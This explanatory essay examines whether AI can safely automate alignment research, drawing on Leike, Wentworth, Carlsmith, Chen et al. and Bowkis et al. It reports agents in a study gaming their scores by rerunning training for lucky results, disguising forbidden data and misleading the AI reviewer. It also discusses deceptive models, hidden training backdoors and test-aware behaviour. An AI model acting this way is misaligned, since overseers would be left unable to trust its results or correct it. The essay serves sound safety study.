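*Alignment* research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Developers may rely on this research when they decide whether to release a new model, so a mistake that reviewers miss could do far more harm than a bug in an app. Some alignment researchers still want AI to do most of their work. They expect people to stay in control by judging the results, which they think is much easier than producing them.

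### Why researchers want to hand over the work

In 2023, OpenAI set up a team that aimed to solve alignment within four years for *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, describes the plan. The team would build a trustworthy AI that does alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

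The main reason for plans to have AI do alignment research is speed. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), worries that AI will greatly speed up the development of more capable models. If safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans, they will probably run out of time.

The first AI researcher wouldn't have to be superintelligent, because it would only have to help people align a slightly more capable successor, which would help align the next one, and so on. At each step, people have to decide whether the research is good enough to build on. If they accept a flawed method, they may use it to train the next researcher.

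### Smartphones, employees and conference papers

In a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued for relying on human judgment because evaluating is easier than generating in many areas of life. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and an employer can assess an employee in much less time than the job takes.

His most relevant example is the NeurIPS experiment with two review committees. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it, yet the committees reached the same decision 77% of the time. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time. The reviews therefore contain some information, but less than a reader might infer from the 77% alone. Agreement between committees also doesn't show that the accepted papers are right.

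Leike also pointed out that if people can't recognise good alignment research, even a human researcher who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else to use it. This is a good reply to anyone who trusts human researchers but thinks nobody can evaluate an AI's work, though it doesn't show that people can evaluate either kind of work.

The essay lists exceptions too. Signing one's name is easier than checking whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what the pills contain, and many supplements are of poor quality. A reviewer who suspects that a program contains a trap can't safely run it to find out, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the trap. An AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code.

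### The sore neck

John Wentworth, who offered the halting problem as a counterexample in mathematics, thinks these exceptions are closer to the norm. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he predicts that the main bottleneck in delegating alignment research will be the client's ignorance. An expert can give the client something that looks right, and both may wrongly believe they have understood each other.

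In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth expects that most of the things in his house have flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid if he had known about them. For example, his screen may be at a height that makes him bend his neck without noticing, so that hours later his neck is sore and he doesn't know why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice, and Wentworth expects AI to produce alignment research with the same kind of flaw. If people's survival depends on a property they can't check, that property alone can be enough to cause a disaster. His examples include whether an AI is strategically deceiving its developers.

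One reader replied that Wentworth had refuted the wrong claim. Leike's principle is that checking is *easier* than producing, and Wentworth shows only that checking isn't *easy*. A refrigerator with hidden flaws is still better than one its owner would have built, and this is a good reason to let AI do research that people would otherwise do worse. However, a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs a correct verdict, and the fact that producing the research would have been even harder doesn't make the verdict correct.

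Another reader divided work that is hard to check into two kinds. In the first, the reviewer knows that she doesn't understand the work, so she can reject it or ask for a simpler version. The danger comes from the second kind, which she wrongly feels sure about. Rejecting everything unclear is practical when there are many candidates, but it can't reduce how often she accepts mistakes that look clear, such as Wentworth's sore neck.

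The first reader also gave an argument for delegating that doesn't depend on how hard checking is. Suppose people already have AI systems twice as smart as themselves and must align systems four times as smart. If the existing systems are aligned, their help improves the odds. If they aren't, more research by humans alone probably won't be enough. The argument takes progress in AI as given, so it doesn't apply to a developer who could delay the next model on finding that the current one can't be trusted.

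### Experiments, proofs and just thinking about it

Leike and Wentworth both speak of alignment research as if all of it were about equally hard to judge. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" work, they check whether a clear measure has improved, such as how often a model tells lies on a test.
- In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and which explanation fits the data. Carlsmith includes mathematics here, because people can check proofs by reliable formal methods.
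- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods can settle the question, so people mostly have to think about it. An example would be an argument about what a model would do if it had a real chance to seize power.

Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the first two, because science has a good record of making progress that experts agree on. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future, which resemble conceptual alignment research, have a much weaker record. He proposes automating experimental research first and using it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

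He also notes that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A detective may believe Bob's detailed alibi partly because she doubts that Bob could invent such a consistent story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Researchers likewise trust a colleague's paper partly because they know the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less such evidence about an AI, so they need to check its results more thoroughly or learn more about how it works.

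### Ten failures with a score

Researchers now know in some detail how well AI does the "number go up" kind of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The work was part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, and the models to be fixed were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

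Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the questions. For each benchmark, the program calculated

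**share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)**

If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark, it closes half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. Closing half of the gap on each of three benchmarks gives 50%, but closing 80% on two of them and nothing on the third gives zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

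Scores rose on all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one in all ten cases. The improvements held when the researchers applied the leading methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When an AI auditor invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour, in conversations of up to five turns, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

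The evidence that the methods left the models' other abilities intact is weaker. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if it clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Because each test had only a few hundred questions, this check could miss a drop of about 10 percentage points. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

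### One attempt against 150

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

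However, the researchers had only one attempt and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored at most zero or failed the check on other abilities. With feedback, a researcher might have found that a method worked on two benchmarks and needed a small change for the third.

The agents' winner was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while there were only about four human ideas per failure, so some of its lead is luck. If all the methods, human and AI, were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would score on average about 2.6 standard deviations above its true quality, and the best of four about 1.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The hidden benchmark is better evidence that the methods work, because its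 scores weren't used to pick the top-ranked method. But it doesn't show that the agents' methods are better than the human ones.

The difference in cost is harder to dispute. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, excluding the computers used for training, while employing one researcher for eight hours costs $1,200. For that money, a laboratory can get around 150 tested methods from agents or one untested idea from a researcher.

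Human ideas didn't improve the agents' search either. In 30 further runs that started from a researcher's idea, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. For these tasks, people contributed most by choosing the benchmarks. When the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to the hidden benchmark.

Some agents tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent retrained the same model hoping for a lucky score, and one agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others disguised forbidden training data or misled the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of these methods was reported as a winner. But the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that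 this model could recognise.

### Mistakes that get past the reviewer

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers are most concerned about alignment research tasks that are hard to supervise, where human judgment errs systematically.

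One such task is deciding what a test result implies. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they test its honesty in harmless situations and then judge how much the results imply about dangerous ones. Another task is combining hundreds of such results into one estimate of the risk.

Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes on these tasks to be harder to spot than a person's, because developers train AI on human approval. Suppose a set of research papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 of the 100 errors. If training had already removed 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 26 errors would remain, 18 of them subtle, and reviewers with the same catch rates would find only 9.

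In this example, training still reduces missed errors from 26 to 17, so concentrating errors where reviewers are weak isn't a disaster by itself. It becomes one if AI also produces ten times as many papers, or if it makes new kinds of subtle mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect both. Their example of a subtle mistake is an agent that saves a test for deception in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test might see the name and behave well, and a human reviewer might not think to check for something that no human researcher would do.

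Combining results is difficult because studies by similar models can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and ten studies test it. A safe model passes every study, and a dangerous one passes each with probability one half. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is dangerous is about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and would pass any model, the chance that it is dangerous is about 9%, and a thousand more studies with the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

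In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. In alignment, developers may discover the mistake only after they have released a dangerous model. Carlsmith draws a related contrast with research on making AI more capable, where an error may ruin a training run but developers can usually try again.

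### Whether the benchmarks answer the argument

The Anthropic study avoids many of these problems because Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. A program checked whether a method worked, so an agent couldn't succeed just by writing a persuasive paper. The hidden benchmarks also tested whether an improvement extends beyond the tests that guided it, which people usually have to judge.

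But someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks measure what matters. A model that lies less on a test may be more honest, or it may have learned to be honest only in situations that resemble tests. The invented scenarios only partly address this worry, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented them and judged the answers. Claude agents had also developed the methods, so a blind spot shared by Claude models could have affected every stage.

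The agents' methods were also less varied than their number suggests. Against sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and against power-seeking, 95% used the same general kind of training. Human researchers can converge too, and the best human and AI ideas against deception both trained the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure. Convergence did no visible harm here because a method that didn't work would have scored badly on the benchmarks, but without a benchmark it could lead every agent to make the same mistake.

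The study shows that a useful part of alignment research can be automated now, but it doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The two groups disagree less about the evidence than their papers' titles suggest. It is still unclear how much of the work that matters for superintelligence can ever be scored reliably.

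In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, argues that this share may be large enough. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example with automated audits of a model's behaviour. He thinks decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. But those decisions can be the most important ones. Choosing the ten failures and their benchmarks may have taken less work than testing 1,601 methods, but it determined what those tests could achieve.

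### Learning from tasks that people can grade

If people can't grade a task reliably, developers could train an AI on similar tasks that people can grade and hope the ability carries over. Carlsmith explains how to test this with physics problems. Suppose people can grade problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. Developers train the AI on the first level and check whether it also does well on the second. If it does, this is some evidence that it will do well on the third.

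The last step is still a guess, because nobody can grade the third level. A deceptive AI could also do well only where its developers can check its work. Bowkis and colleagues add that the easier task may have the same flaw as the evaluation it comes from. For instance, developers who want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but those tests may measure honesty poorly.

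Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of its successor, the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, raised the early version's score on automated audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

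This result is encouraging for the plan of having each model help align the next. But the audits that produced the 65% had also guided the search, so the score probably includes some luck. The early version had already received some training with alignment data. And Sonnet 5 didn't have to judge whether its successor was safe, which the plan eventually requires.

### Helping people to judge

The other proposal is *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. A reviewer may not find a bug in a large program, but if an AI identifies the faulty line and an input that exposes the bug, she can check the claim. Researchers have also proposed splitting a hard question into easier ones, or having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

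To test whether such help works, researchers need tasks that are hard for people but have known answers. Leike (2023) describes a way to make them in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI. Researchers take a real answer from an AI, plant a flaw in it, and show people either the original or the flawed version. They can then measure how often people find the flaw with and without help. OpenAI had tried something similar with text summaries, and people who saw criticisms written by an AI found about 50% more flaws.

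That experiment used a task that isn't very hard for people. People had also planted the flaws, which may be easier to find than those an AI makes by itself. An audience member pointed out that a planted flaw may also leave traces in the style of the text, so an evaluator could detect the tampering without understanding the mistake.

More recent results on hard tasks are less encouraging. Leike wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's scalable oversight research had focused on hard, vague tasks for a good part of 2025 without making much progress. His best guess is that the vague tasks for which researchers have reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so the techniques have nothing to improve. If he is right, the lack of progress may be due more to the available test tasks than to the techniques, but developers still lack evidence that the techniques work on the tasks they need them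 for.

Carlsmith doubts that splitting up questions can always help. A large team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if someone divided it into many small tasks and AI systems debated each one. He expects research at the level of the best human experts to be much easier to evaluate than superhuman research, and the plan needs only expert-level research at first.

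Bowkis and colleagues think the smaller questions may be hard to settle too. For example, experts could disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next real model, as much as they do about the original question. Someone also has to combine the answers, and existing methods for doing so don't account for answers that may be wrong for the same reason.

Leike suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the results, and having them repeat the most interesting experiments several times. Repetition protects against exploiting luck, which was the main form of cheating in the Anthropic study, but not against a mistaken assumption that all copies of the model share. A reader of Leike's essay added that vague judgments occur throughout research, such as what to plot or which pattern is worth reporting, so people can't check them separately from the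 rest of the work.

Two of Bowkis and colleagues' proposals would at least measure the problem. One is to give non-experts AI help on questions that only experts can answer, and use the experts' verdicts to see how often the non-experts are fooled. The other is to have agents continue real research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended, so that the outcome is known but the agents can't have memorised it. Both tests need someone who already knows the answer, so they could show whether AI helps a biologist judge a physics paper, but not whether it helps the best alignment researchers judge work that no human yet understands.
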